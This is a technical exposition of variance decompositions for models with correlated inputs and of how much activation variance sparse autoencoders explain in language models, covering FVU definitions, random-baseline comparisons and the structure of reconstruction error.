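Correlation can make a function look more additive. When the inputs are independent, the main effects of 2x1 + x2 + 2x1x2 explain 56% of its variance. At a correlation of 0.8, they together explain 85% (8.2 of 9.64). The inputs then match in 90% of cases, so their product is nearly constant and adds little variance.

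### When the components are unique

Hierarchical orthogonality gives a unique answer only if the inputs are not too dependent. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) proves uniqueness under a condition on the probability density, which measures how common each combination of input values is. For every way of dividing the inputs into two groups, the density of each combination must be at least some fixed positive fraction of its density if the groups were independent. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the rarest combinations have a probability of 0.05, compared with 0.25 under independence, so the fraction is 0.2 and the condition holds.

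Owen and Prieur object that this condition fails in many ordinary cases. It fails for normally distributed inputs with any nonzero correlation, for a design problem in which one dimension can never exceed another, and for any dataset with a "hole", a combination of values that never occurs even though each value occurs separately.

Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, prove uniqueness under two different conditions. The first is that no group of inputs completely determines an input outside the group. The second is that a matrix built from the strongest possible correlations between groups is positive definite, which excludes dependence that is too close to perfect. They also point out that hierarchical orthogonality is a choice. Other rules for separating an interaction from its smaller components could give a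 different decomposition of the same function under the same distribution.

If one input determines another, the split becomes arbitrary. Suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal. Then x1 + x2, 2x1 and 2x2 have the same value on every input that occurs, and no data from this distribution can show which formula the model uses. In a less extreme case, two 0/1 inputs a and b are never both 1. Then a OR b equals a + b on every input that occurs, though only a OR b has an interaction on the full grid, which includes (1, 1).

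### Dividing the variance that inputs share

When main effects are correlated, their variances no longer add up to the variance of f, because the variance of a sum also includes twice the covariance of each pair of terms. For f = x1 + x2 with a correlation of 0.8:

3.6 = 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8

Each input has a variance of its own that makes up 28% of the total, and the remaining 44% exists only because the inputs tend to move together. Chastaing and colleagues give half of each covariance to each component involved:

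index of a component = (its variance + its covariances with the other components) ÷ variance of f

Each input then gets (1 + 0.8) ÷ 3.6 = 50%. These indices always add to 100%, and with independent inputs they are the ordinary Sobol indices, but they can be negative. If f = 2x1 + x2 and the correlation is −0.8, the variance of f is 4 + 1 − 3.2 = 1.8. The index of x1 is (4 − 1.6) ÷ 1.8 = 133%, and the index of x2 is (1 − 1.6) ÷ 1.8 = −33%. Owen and Prieur consider this a conceptual flaw, because an input that the function ignores has an index of zero and so ranks above an input that the function uses but whose index is negative.

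They favor Shapley effects, which apply the Shapley value to the variance of the output instead of to a single prediction. The value of a group of inputs is the share of the variance that the best prediction from that group explains. As with SHAP values, each input gets the average of what it adds over all orders, and two inputs have only two orders:

Shapley effect of x1 = ½ × (share explained by x1 alone + share that x1 adds after x2)

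For f = x1 + x2, this is ½ × (90% + 10%) = 50% for each input. Shapley effects are never negative, since an extra input can't make the best prediction worse, and they exist even if the distribution has holes. With independent inputs, they divide each interaction's variance equally among its inputs, so an input's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total Sobol indices. However, computing them requires the explained share of every group of inputs, and d inputs form 2^d − 1 groups.

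The two methods can differ even on whether an input matters. Suppose f = x1, so the model does not use x2, which has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. The table compares this case with the two above.

| Function and correlation | Input | Share explained alone | Share added last | Covariance-based index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2, 0.8 | x1 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| | x2 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
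| 2x1 + x2, −0.8 | x1 | 80% | 80% | 133% | 80% |
| | x2 | 20% | 20% | −33% | 20% |
| x1, 0.8 | x1 | 100% | 36% | 100% | 68% |
| | x2 | 64% | 0% | 0% | 32% |

In the last case, the Shapley effect gives x2 about a third of the credit because knowing x2 helps to predict the output. That figure is reasonable for an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's scores track an applicant's neighborhood, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know which inputs the program uses. For the engineer, x2 should get zero credit.

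### Computing the components

For a long time, the theory for dependent inputs lacked a convenient formula. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still describes computing the components in practice as a difficult, open problem. It uses TreeHFD, an algorithm that estimates them from an ensemble of decision trees and a sample of data.

In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere and colleagues give explicit building blocks for continuous inputs. For each group of inputs, they multiply together one polynomial per input and divide by the joint density of the group. The polynomials are Legendre polynomials, which average to zero over the input's range when all values count equally. For two inputs, a building block is

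ξ(x1, x2) = φ(x1) × ψ(x2) ÷ density of (x1, x2)

To check whether ξ is orthogonal to a function h(x1), we multiply the two and average over the data, weighting each point by its density. The density cancels the denominator, leaving the unweighted integral of φ(x1) × h(x1) × ψ(x2). The integral of ψ over x2 is zero, so the whole integral is zero. Every weighted sum of these blocks is therefore a pure interaction, however correlated the inputs are. Ferrere and colleagues prove that the blocks can represent any function with finite variance in exactly one way. We can then find the components by estimating the coefficients with least squares.

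The proof assumes that the inputs lie in a bounded box and that their density is bounded above and away from zero throughout it, so every region of the box must contain some data. In practice, the density also has to be estimated.

As a test, the researchers trained models on six standard datasets and measured how much of the variance of each model's output the low-order components explained. They used main effects alone for some models and added pairs for others. These are the explained shares for the two kinds of black box:

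| Dataset | Inputs | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 8 | 92% (with pairs) | 91% (with pairs) |
| California housing | 8 | 86% (with pairs) | 88% (main effects) |
| Census income | 14 | 91% (main effects) | 94% (main effects) |
| Electrical grid | 12 | 89% (with pairs) | 95% (with pairs) |
| Diabetes | 8 | 85% (with pairs) | 99% (with pairs) |
| Superconductivity | 81 | 86% (main effects) | 89% (main effects) |

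The R² was above 0.8 on every dataset, including for two kinds of model that are simple by design. Unlike most comparisons of low-order models with black boxes, this one measures the black boxes' outputs and not just success at the task. At least some of the missing 1–15% is estimation error rather than high-order interaction. On the California data, the method reached only 89% for an explainable boosting machine, which contains no interactions beyond pairs. The other 11% must be estimation error, so much of XGBoost's missing 14% could be as well.

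Low-order components do much worse on some other problems. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar formula for categorical inputs, with probabilities in place of densities. Main effects explained nearly all of a classifier's output on a dataset of mushrooms, but only 45% for a model of the board game Connect Four, 36% for a model of the video game Dota 2 and 0.3% for a model that classified poker hands. The poker figure is so low because a pair or a flush depends on how the cards match, and a single card gives almost no information about that.

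The categorical formula works for any pattern of dependence, but the components are unique only if every combination of categories occurs. The mushroom dataset has 22 inputs with about 10¹⁴ possible combinations, but only 8,124 observations. For such data, the algorithm goes through the candidate building blocks from the lowest order upward and keeps each one that the earlier ones can't already reproduce. This favors simple explanations, but the outcome can depend on the order of the list. In one test, the function was the sign of x1 − x2 + 0.5x3, and x3 always equaled x2. The algorithm reproduced the function without using x3. If x3 had come before x2 in the list, the algorithm would have left out x2 instead.

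### Combinations that never occur

A common way to avoid the difficulties of dependent inputs is to treat the inputs as independent and draw each one separately. Hooker warned that standard diagnostics can then put too much emphasis on the model's behavior where data are extremely rare. For instance, a model of house prices would have to price homes in the ocean. Nothing in training makes the model's predictions sensible in such regions, but they can still dominate the averages.

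In the earlier example, only the combinations (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) occur, each with probability one third. One model computes a + b, and a second does the same except that it outputs 10 at (1, 1). The models agree on every input that occurs. If an analyst samples a and b independently from their marginal distributions, however, (1, 1) makes up one ninth of the sample. Main effects then explain 100% of the first model's variance and 65% of the second's. The other 35% is interaction, which appears only because the sample includes (1, 1), a combination that never occurs.

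The common form of SHAP has this problem. As Herren and colleagues describe, the software makes synthetic inputs by taking some values from the case under study and the rest from a background case. With d inputs there are 2^d such mixtures, and only the case under study and the background case are sure to be real. Reading SHAP values as sums of ANOVA components requires averaging over a distribution with independent inputs, even if the real inputs are correlated.

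Hooker's generalized decomposition instead weights each combination of inputs by how often it occurs, which makes it better for describing what a model does on its usual data. Someone who wants to know how the model would respond to unfamiliar inputs needs to test unusual combinations, but should report those results separately because the explained share is then measured on a different distribution.

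### The total share and its division

Much of this ambiguity disappears if we ask only how much an approximation can explain in total. Once the distribution and the class of approximations are fixed, the highest possible explained share is a single number. For sums of functions of at most K inputs, the best approximation's predictions are also unique. Suppose g and h both have the lowest possible mean squared error. Their average, (g + h) ÷ 2, belongs to the same class, and its error is lower than theirs by a quarter of the mean squared difference between g and h. Nothing in the class can have a lower error, so that difference must be zero, and g and h agree on every input that occurs. The argument also holds when the inputs are correlated.

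Researchers can also estimate this best approximation from data. Stone (1994), in *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products*, shows that under suitable conditions the error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−s/(2s + d)). Here n is the number of data points, s measures how smooth the components are, and d is the largest number of inputs in any component. The total number of inputs does not appear in the exponent. With s = 2, a thousand times more data reduces the error about 16-fold for main effects alone and 10-fold with pairwise interactions, but less than 3-fold with interactions of ten inputs.

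The split of the total among parts is not guaranteed to be unique. For f = x1 + x2 with a correlation of 0.8, an additive approximation explains 100% of the variance, but the share credited to x1 can be 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the rule for assigning credit. If the two inputs are always equal, the total is still 100%, but even the coefficients are not unique. With sparse autoencoders, different learned dictionaries can reach the same explained share with different reconstructions. This is possible because the average of two sparse reconstructions may use twice as many latents and fall outside the permitted class.

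## How much activation variance a sparse autoencoder reconstructs

For an SAE, the FVU is the average squared length of the residual x − x̂ divided by the average squared distance of the activation x from its mean, with both averages taken over the tokens in a sample of text. Korznikov and colleagues use this formula. Their SAEs from 2026 explained 80–89% of the variance:

| Model | Layer | Activation dimensions | Latents | L0 | Explained share |
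|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 of 26 | 2,304 | 73,728 | 160 | 85.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19 of 26 | 2,304 | 73,728 | 160 | 88.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 4,096 | 131,072 | 160 | 80.5% |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs reached the same figures to one decimal place. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent strengths across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless its strength exceeds a learned threshold.

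### More active latents and larger dictionaries

For a fixed dictionary, the best reconstruction with 101 latents is at least as good as the best one with 100, because the extra latent can have a strength of zero. Trained SAEs also tend to reconstruct better with more latents, although they don't find the best reconstruction. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 20 to 100 on a set of artificial activations, the share of variance explained rose from 80% to 89% for BatchTopK and from 90% to 95% for TopK. Using five times as many latents therefore removed about half of the unexplained variance.

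Researchers therefore usually compare SAEs by plotting the share of variance explained against L0, with a separately trained SAE for each point. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) instead trains a single SAE that works at any L0 up to 128. With 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat SAEs trained for one L0 each.

There is no standard L0. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) studies public SAEs for Gemma-3 models with 16,384 latents and an L0 of only 10–20, so the share of variance reconstructed at an L0 of 160 is weak evidence of how much these SAEs reconstruct. The lowest L0 with a tolerable error isn't necessarily the right one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that latents blend correlated features when L0 is too low and form other meaningless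 mixtures when it is too high.

Larger dictionaries also explain more, with diminishing returns. The survey gives a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to public SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^−0.317

This works out to 69% of activation variance explained with 16,384 latents, 75% with 131,072 and 78% with about a million. Extrapolated beyond the sizes measured, the curve levels off at 81%.

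The share of variance an SAE explains also depends on the text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of two Gemma-2 models. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Google's general-purpose SAEs of the same size at every L0 tested. A general-purpose SAE also needs latents for code, recipes and other kinds of text, so its lower score on medical text is not surprising.

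### Two definitions of the unexplained fraction

Papers and software use at least two formulas under the name "fraction of variance unexplained". One divides the average squared error by the average squared distance from the mean, as above. The other computes the ratio for each token separately and then averages the ratios. Take two tokens from a long text:

| Token | Squared distance from the mean | Squared error | Ratio |
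|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the mean | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Close to the mean | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

The ratio of averages is 5.5 ÷ 101, or 5.4% unexplained. The average of ratios is (5% + 50%) ÷ 2, or 27.5% unexplained. The explained share of the same reconstructions is therefore 94.6% by the first method and 72.5% by the second.

Only the ratio of averages matches R², and "FVU" means this version throughout these sections. It gives most weight to tokens far from the mean, which contribute most of the variance. The average of ratios counts every token equally, but it isn't a fraction of the variance, and a few tokens very close to the mean can dominate it. For example, a token with a squared distance from the mean of 0.01 and a squared error of 0.5 has a ratio of 5,000%.

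SAELens and SAEBench, two widely used software packages for SAEs, have used the average of ratios. In one comparison of many SAEs, the two definitions gave roughly proportional values within a layer, but the factor differed between neighboring layers. Either definition can therefore rank SAEs for the same layer, but figures from different layers or papers are comparable only if they use the same formula. A third definition averages the FVU of each activation dimension. Unlike the other two, it changes if we rotate the axes.

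### The mean and very large activations

Some code computes the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) without subtracting the mean, dividing the average squared error by the average squared length of the activations instead of their variance. The average squared length equals the variance plus the squared length of the mean, so the FVU comes out lower unless the mean is zero. If the variance is 100, the squared length of the mean is 300 and the average squared error is 20, the FVU is 20% with the mean subtracted and 5% without.

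O'Neill et al. and *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* instead divide the variance of the residual by the variance of x, which ignores any constant error. By that formula, the rule that scored every loan applicant three points too low would have an explained share of 100% instead of 10%. The difference should be small for an SAE on text like its training data, because the SAE learns an offset that removes most constant error, but it can be larger on unfamiliar text.

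Unusually large activations can matter much more. In many language models, the first token of a text has an activation far larger than the rest. Suppose that 99 ordinary tokens each have a squared distance from the mean of 100 and a squared error of 30, while one huge token has a squared distance of 100,000 and a squared error of 1,000. The SAE misses 30% on every ordinary token, but over all 100 tokens the FVU is 3,970 ÷ 109,900, or 3.6%, and the explained share is 96%. The huge token supplies 91% of the variance, so reconstructing it well is almost enough to produce a high explained share. The average of the per-token ratios is still 29.7%.

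An SAE can also devote many latents to such variance. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for the direction with the highest variance. Disrupting that direction had no effect on the model's behavior after the first token, and an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used only two latents for it. O'Neill and colleagues leave out the tokens at the start of each text. Anyone comparing two shares of explained variance needs to know whether both measurements left out those tokens.

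### Clustering and principal components

An explained share of 85% may be evidence for the superposition hypothesis, which proposes that activations are sums of a few features. One way to check is to measure how much variance a method explains without that assumption. K-means clustering sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. In SAE terms, its L0 is 1 and its feature strength is always 1, so it cannot describe a token as a combination of concepts.

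In an informal test on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, a small open model with 512-dimensional activations, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explained 72–87% of the variance. That is about as much as basic SAEs of the same size explain, though better SAEs often exceed 90%. In a separate test on GPT-2, k-means with 3,072 clusters explained about 87%, compared with 95% for an SAE with 32 active latents.

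The Pythia result originally looked far worse for SAEs, mostly because the clustering and SAE scores were calculated differently. The clustering scores were ratios of averages, while the SAE scores, taken from SAEBench, were averages of ratios. With this mismatch, clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with an L0 above 100 seemed to match it. The first version also mistakenly left out subtracting the mean, but this barely changed the numbers.

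The researcher who ran the test considered the corrected result evidence neither for nor against SAEs. On a logarithmic plot, the clusters and the SAEs fall roughly along one line, so clustering does about as well as expected for an L0 of 1. The SAEs were also small and perhaps weak. Sixteen thousand clusters can cover a 512-dimensional space fairly well, and clustering may do worse on larger models, where a token may belong to many groups at once. The test also measured only activations, and a reconstruction that preserves the model's predictions would be more impressive. These are good reasons not to dismiss SAEs, but the result does weaken the argument that a high share of explained variance is evidence of superposition, since a method that allows only one cluster per token achieves most of that share.

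Another baseline is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the k directions that explain the most variance when every token must use the same set. If an SAE explains more variance than PCA with the same number of active directions, then choosing different directions for different tokens helps. On Pythia-70M, clustering after a PCA step did roughly as well as basic SAEs.

PCA is a fairly easy baseline for sparse dictionaries to beat. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on weights instead of activations, reconstructing the unembedding matrices of four models throughout training. The sparse dictionary explained 81–92% of the variance using 1.2–2.3% of its entries for each token, and in the Pythia models PCA needed far more components to match it. According to Shi and colleagues, SAEs also score higher than principal components and individual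 neurons on tests of interpretability and concept detection.

### True features in artificial data

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., February 2026) tests more directly whether an SAE must learn the right features to score well. In its first experiment, described earlier, SAEs explained 71% of the variance of artificial activations, but three of the four kinds of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the true directions.

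The activations had only 100 dimensions, but the setup otherwise favored the SAEs. They had exactly as many latents as there were true directions (3,200), and their average number of active latents (L0) matched the average number of active directions (20). A direction counted as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

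In a simpler version where all the features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on each token leaves less room for alternative solutions. In the version with the 7–9% result, the most common features were about 20,000 times as common as the rarest, and the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the common ones.

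This failure looks larger when measured by the number of features missed than by how often those features occur. At the experiment's feature frequencies, the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all feature occurrences. TopK recovered 43% of features, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99% of occurrences. Training an SAE to minimize squared error does little to make it learn the rest. Missing these rare features may be acceptable when summarizing typical text, but not when looking for a rare and dangerous behavior.

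The artificial features occurred independently, unlike real features, which are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the SAEs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset whose features are correlated and hierarchical. With 20 active latents, BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was only 0.32. TopK explained 90%, with a similarity of 0.64.

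### SAEs with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stays random:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent has a random direction that never changes, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random, so chance decides which activations each latent responds to. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.
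- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The third version was based on how one SAE changed during ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions were still close to where they had started.

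All versions were trained on the same 500 million tokens. The interpretability test gave a language model automated descriptions of 200 latents and measured how well it could use each description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate the latent. Half of the texts did, so guessing would score 0.5. The probing test measured how well one or five latents could identify a concept such as a text's language or a person's profession. The editing test replaced the activation strengths of some latents on one word with their strengths on another. For example, an edit might be meant to make the model place Paris in Japan while still predicting that Parisians speak French.

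These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs:

| Version | Explained share | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

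The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The frozen decoder's random directions explain 57% of the variance, while a fixed set of 160 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space captures 7% on average (160 ÷ 2,304). The frozen decoder's share is higher partly because the encoder can select a different 160 directions for each token from 73,728, and partly because the directions followed the overall spread of real activations. With directions drawn evenly from the whole space, the share was 43%, still about half of what the fully trained SAE explains.

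The paper's summary says that the baselines "match" trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90 for the trained SAEs), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline in the table matches on everything. Across three layers, two kinds of SAE and five baselines, the fully trained SAE explained a significantly larger share of the variance in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three runs per version, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons doesn't show that the versions are equally good.

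The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any feature, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this doesn't rule out partial alignment after training. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31, the explained share fell to 69%, one-latent probing to 0.64 and editing to 0.68. The probing and editing scores are therefore not very sensitive to exact directions, but this baseline doesn't show that learning the directions is useless.

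### The case for trained SAEs

In their original abstract, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In a revised version, they present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap between them on each test.

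Shi and colleagues add that the baselines still learn a great deal, because everything except the frozen part is trained. They also point to a test by Makelov and colleagues that does distinguish trained from random directions. In this test, GPT-2 small has to predict the right name from a sentence about two people. The researchers try to change its answer in a specific way by editing only a few latents. An SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than fully trained ones. The editing test in *Sanity Checks* was less informative at the other two layers, where trained and random versions all scored near 0.5.

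Noise also makes some of the small gaps hard to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran standard tests repeatedly on the same SAE. On one-latent probing, two single-run scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. The test therefore can't establish either a clear advantage for trained SAEs or equality.

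A related control randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on models with random weights often have reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models. According to a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, several SAE researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the automated method of describing latents.

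The contrast between trained and randomly initialized models is much clearer when researchers know what the model should represent. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Karvonen and colleagues on a model trained to play chess. SAE latents identified 48% of a list of board properties in the trained model, compared with 11% in a randomly initialized one. Simple classifiers trained on the chess model's activations reached 98%, so the SAEs found real information but missed about half of what was there.

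*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that, on artificial data, an SAE's dictionary is poor on its own but is a good starting point for a slower dictionary-learning method. When that method started from a TopK SAE's dictionary, the match with the true features rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. The match began at 0.30 with random directions and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level.

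Some SAEs may look random because their training stopped too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs from different random starting points on a small model that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the SAEs' directions kept becoming more alike for more than 1,000 passes, until their similarity was 2.44 times the level expected of random dictionaries. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also finds that when computing power is limited, reconstruction can appear finished while the similarity is still within 1.5% of the random level. A researcher who stops training once the share of variance explained levels off may therefore stop long before the directions have finished converging.

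## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Researchers call the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct "dark matter". It could be noise, features the SAE has not learned, or structure that a short sum of directions cannot express. A larger dictionary would help with the unlearned features but might do little about the rest.

Even very large SAEs lack features the model seems to have. Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, can list every London borough, but O'Neill and colleagues point out that an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

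### An error that larger dictionaries do not remove

When Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on GPT-4, the error fell smoothly as the number of latents grew. But their formula for this trend fitted much better when it included a constant that did not shrink. For n latents, k of them active on each token, Gao and colleagues give a formula that works out to

FVU = 0.61 × k^0.26 × n^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 × k^−0.085

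Only the first term of the formula depends on n, the number of latents. With a million latents, 128 of them active, the first term is 10% and the second is 18%, so 28% of the variance is unexplained. Even an infinitely large dictionary with 128 active latents would leave 18% unexplained. Allowing more active latents lowers this floor slowly, from 20% at 32 active latents to 18% at 128. The formula applies only when k, the number of active latents, is small.

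The error floor is an extrapolation, and its value is uncertain. When Gao and colleagues fitted the error against training compute, the curve leveled off at 9%. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted scaling laws to 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but they could estimate a floor at only six layers. Most of the other layers had two dictionary sizes, too few to tell a floor from a slow decline. Shi and colleagues caution that the fitted constant describes the curve and is not a proven limit for every method.

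Gao and colleagues suggest that unstructured noise in the activations could explain the constant. When they trained SAEs on random Gaussian data as a control, the error shrank in proportion to n^−0.04, where n is the number of latents, compared with n^−0.26 for real activations from GPT-2 small. At these rates, ten times as many latents would remove 9% of the error on noise and 45% on real activations. If activations contain both noise and features, the error would fall at first and then flatten.

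Noise is hard for an SAE to reconstruct because it varies in every dimension at once, while the SAE can use only a few directions per token. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a version of this for dictionaries of perpendicular directions. If variation is spread evenly over many dimensions and the number of active latents is fixed, the share of variation they capture approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows. Real SAEs have many more directions available and capture more, so the theorem does not give the minimum share they capture.

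### Predicting the residual from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the residual directly, using 329 public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and skipped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct those more easily. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the remaining activations and tested them on the other 97,000.

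One regression used the activation to predict the squared length of the residual and explained 70–95% of its variance, with lower values in the first and last few layers. So a weighted sum of the activation's entries is enough to tell which tokens an SAE will reconstruct badly. Except in the first few layers, the activation predicted the size of the error much better than the token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length or the model's loss did.

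A second regression predicted the residual itself, including its direction. It explained 15% to 72% of the variance, and less as dictionaries grew or L0 increased. The SAEs made their reconstructions about 10% too short, but this accounts for only part of the result. If it were the only error, the residual would be a scaled-down copy of the activation, whereas the predicted residual had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation.

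Engels and colleagues summarize this by saying that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable. Shi and colleagues note that the 15–72% figures are averages over the activation's dimensions, which can differ from the share of the total error that the regression explains. Suppose the error has a variance of 99 in one dimension and 1 in another, and a regression explains 10% of the first and 90% of the second. The average is 50%, but the regression explains only about 11% of the total variance.

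One SAE's errors can also be used to predict another's. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues multiplied a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant and found that the result closely matched a larger SAE's squared error, though the match weakened as the difference in size grew. Larger SAEs therefore have lower error overall, but their errors are still high on mostly the same tokens. A larger SAE may not reconstruct a particular difficult passage well.

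### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues use the second regression to split the residual into two parts:

linear error = Mx + m, where the matrix M and the vector m give the best prediction of x − x̂

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − linear error

nonlinear FVU = FVU of the corrected reconstruction, x̂ + linear error

In a least-squares fit, the prediction and the residual are uncorrelated, so the sparse autoencoder's total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the sum of a linear part and a nonlinear part.

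A missing feature tends to produce linear error. Suppose an activation has two entries, u and v, and the SAE reproduces u but has no latent for v. The error is (0, v), which is a linear function of the activation. Now suppose the latent for u switches on only when u is greater than 1. The error in that entry is u below the threshold and zero above it, which no linear function can reproduce.

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0. Almost all of the improvement came from lower linear error. The same was true for individual tokens. Raising L0, which allows more latents to be active, did reduce the nonlinear error.

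To explain this, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense part that does not fit into a small number of directions. If the SAE learns the most common features first, then

residual = dense part + errors in the learned features + unlearned features

A larger dictionary reduces only the error from unlearned features. The dense part stays the same, and Engels and colleagues propose that the errors in the learned features also stay about the same. This is plausible when L0 is fixed, because the SAE still estimates about the same number of feature strengths for each token. They suspect that these errors make up most of the nonlinear error, and that the linear error comes mostly from unlearned features and the dense part. A predictable residual can therefore still contain noise that was already in the activation.

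They tested this on artificial data with known components. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were activations, hid some of its latents to create unlearned features, and added noise to either the activations or the new reconstructions. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts added. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, so it depends on real activations resembling SAE reconstructions.

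The finding that nonlinear error stays constant as the dictionary grows also applies less broadly than the finding that the residual is predictable. At four other layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with larger dictionaries, although few SAEs were available at those layers.

### How different the two kinds of error are

A regression can split any residual into two parts, so Engels and colleagues checked whether the linear and nonlinear parts behave differently. They chose an SAE with 16,000 latents whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each error. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59% for the nonlinear error. They also generated automated descriptions of 1,000 latents from each new SAE, and the descriptions for the linear-error SAE were about 5 percentage points better at predicting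 when the latents would be active.

The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features that are rarely active together, a linear regression should predict its squared length well. The result therefore suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

These differences are all in the same direction, but the gaps between the new SAEs are modest. An SAE can reconstruct 41% of the variance of the nonlinear error and 46% of the variance of the linear error. Both parts of the error are probably mixtures that contain different proportions of unlearned features.

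Linear and nonlinear error affect the model's predictions about equally for their size, so nonlinear error is not harmless noise. Engels and colleagues replaced an activation with its reconstruction plus one part of the error, and measured how much of the lost prediction accuracy this restored. Each part restored accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps restored slightly more.

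### Attempts to reduce nonlinear error

One possible cause of nonlinear error is that the encoder picks the wrong latents or strengths. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that searches for a good combination separately for each activation, and kept the dictionary and the number of active latents the same. The total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear FVU hardly changed. This is some evidence against the idea that nonlinear error comes mainly from misjudged strengths, since a better search should correct some of those. The researchers suggest that the search fixed only easy linear errors such as shrinkage. The learned directions may also be wrong, which no encoder can fix.

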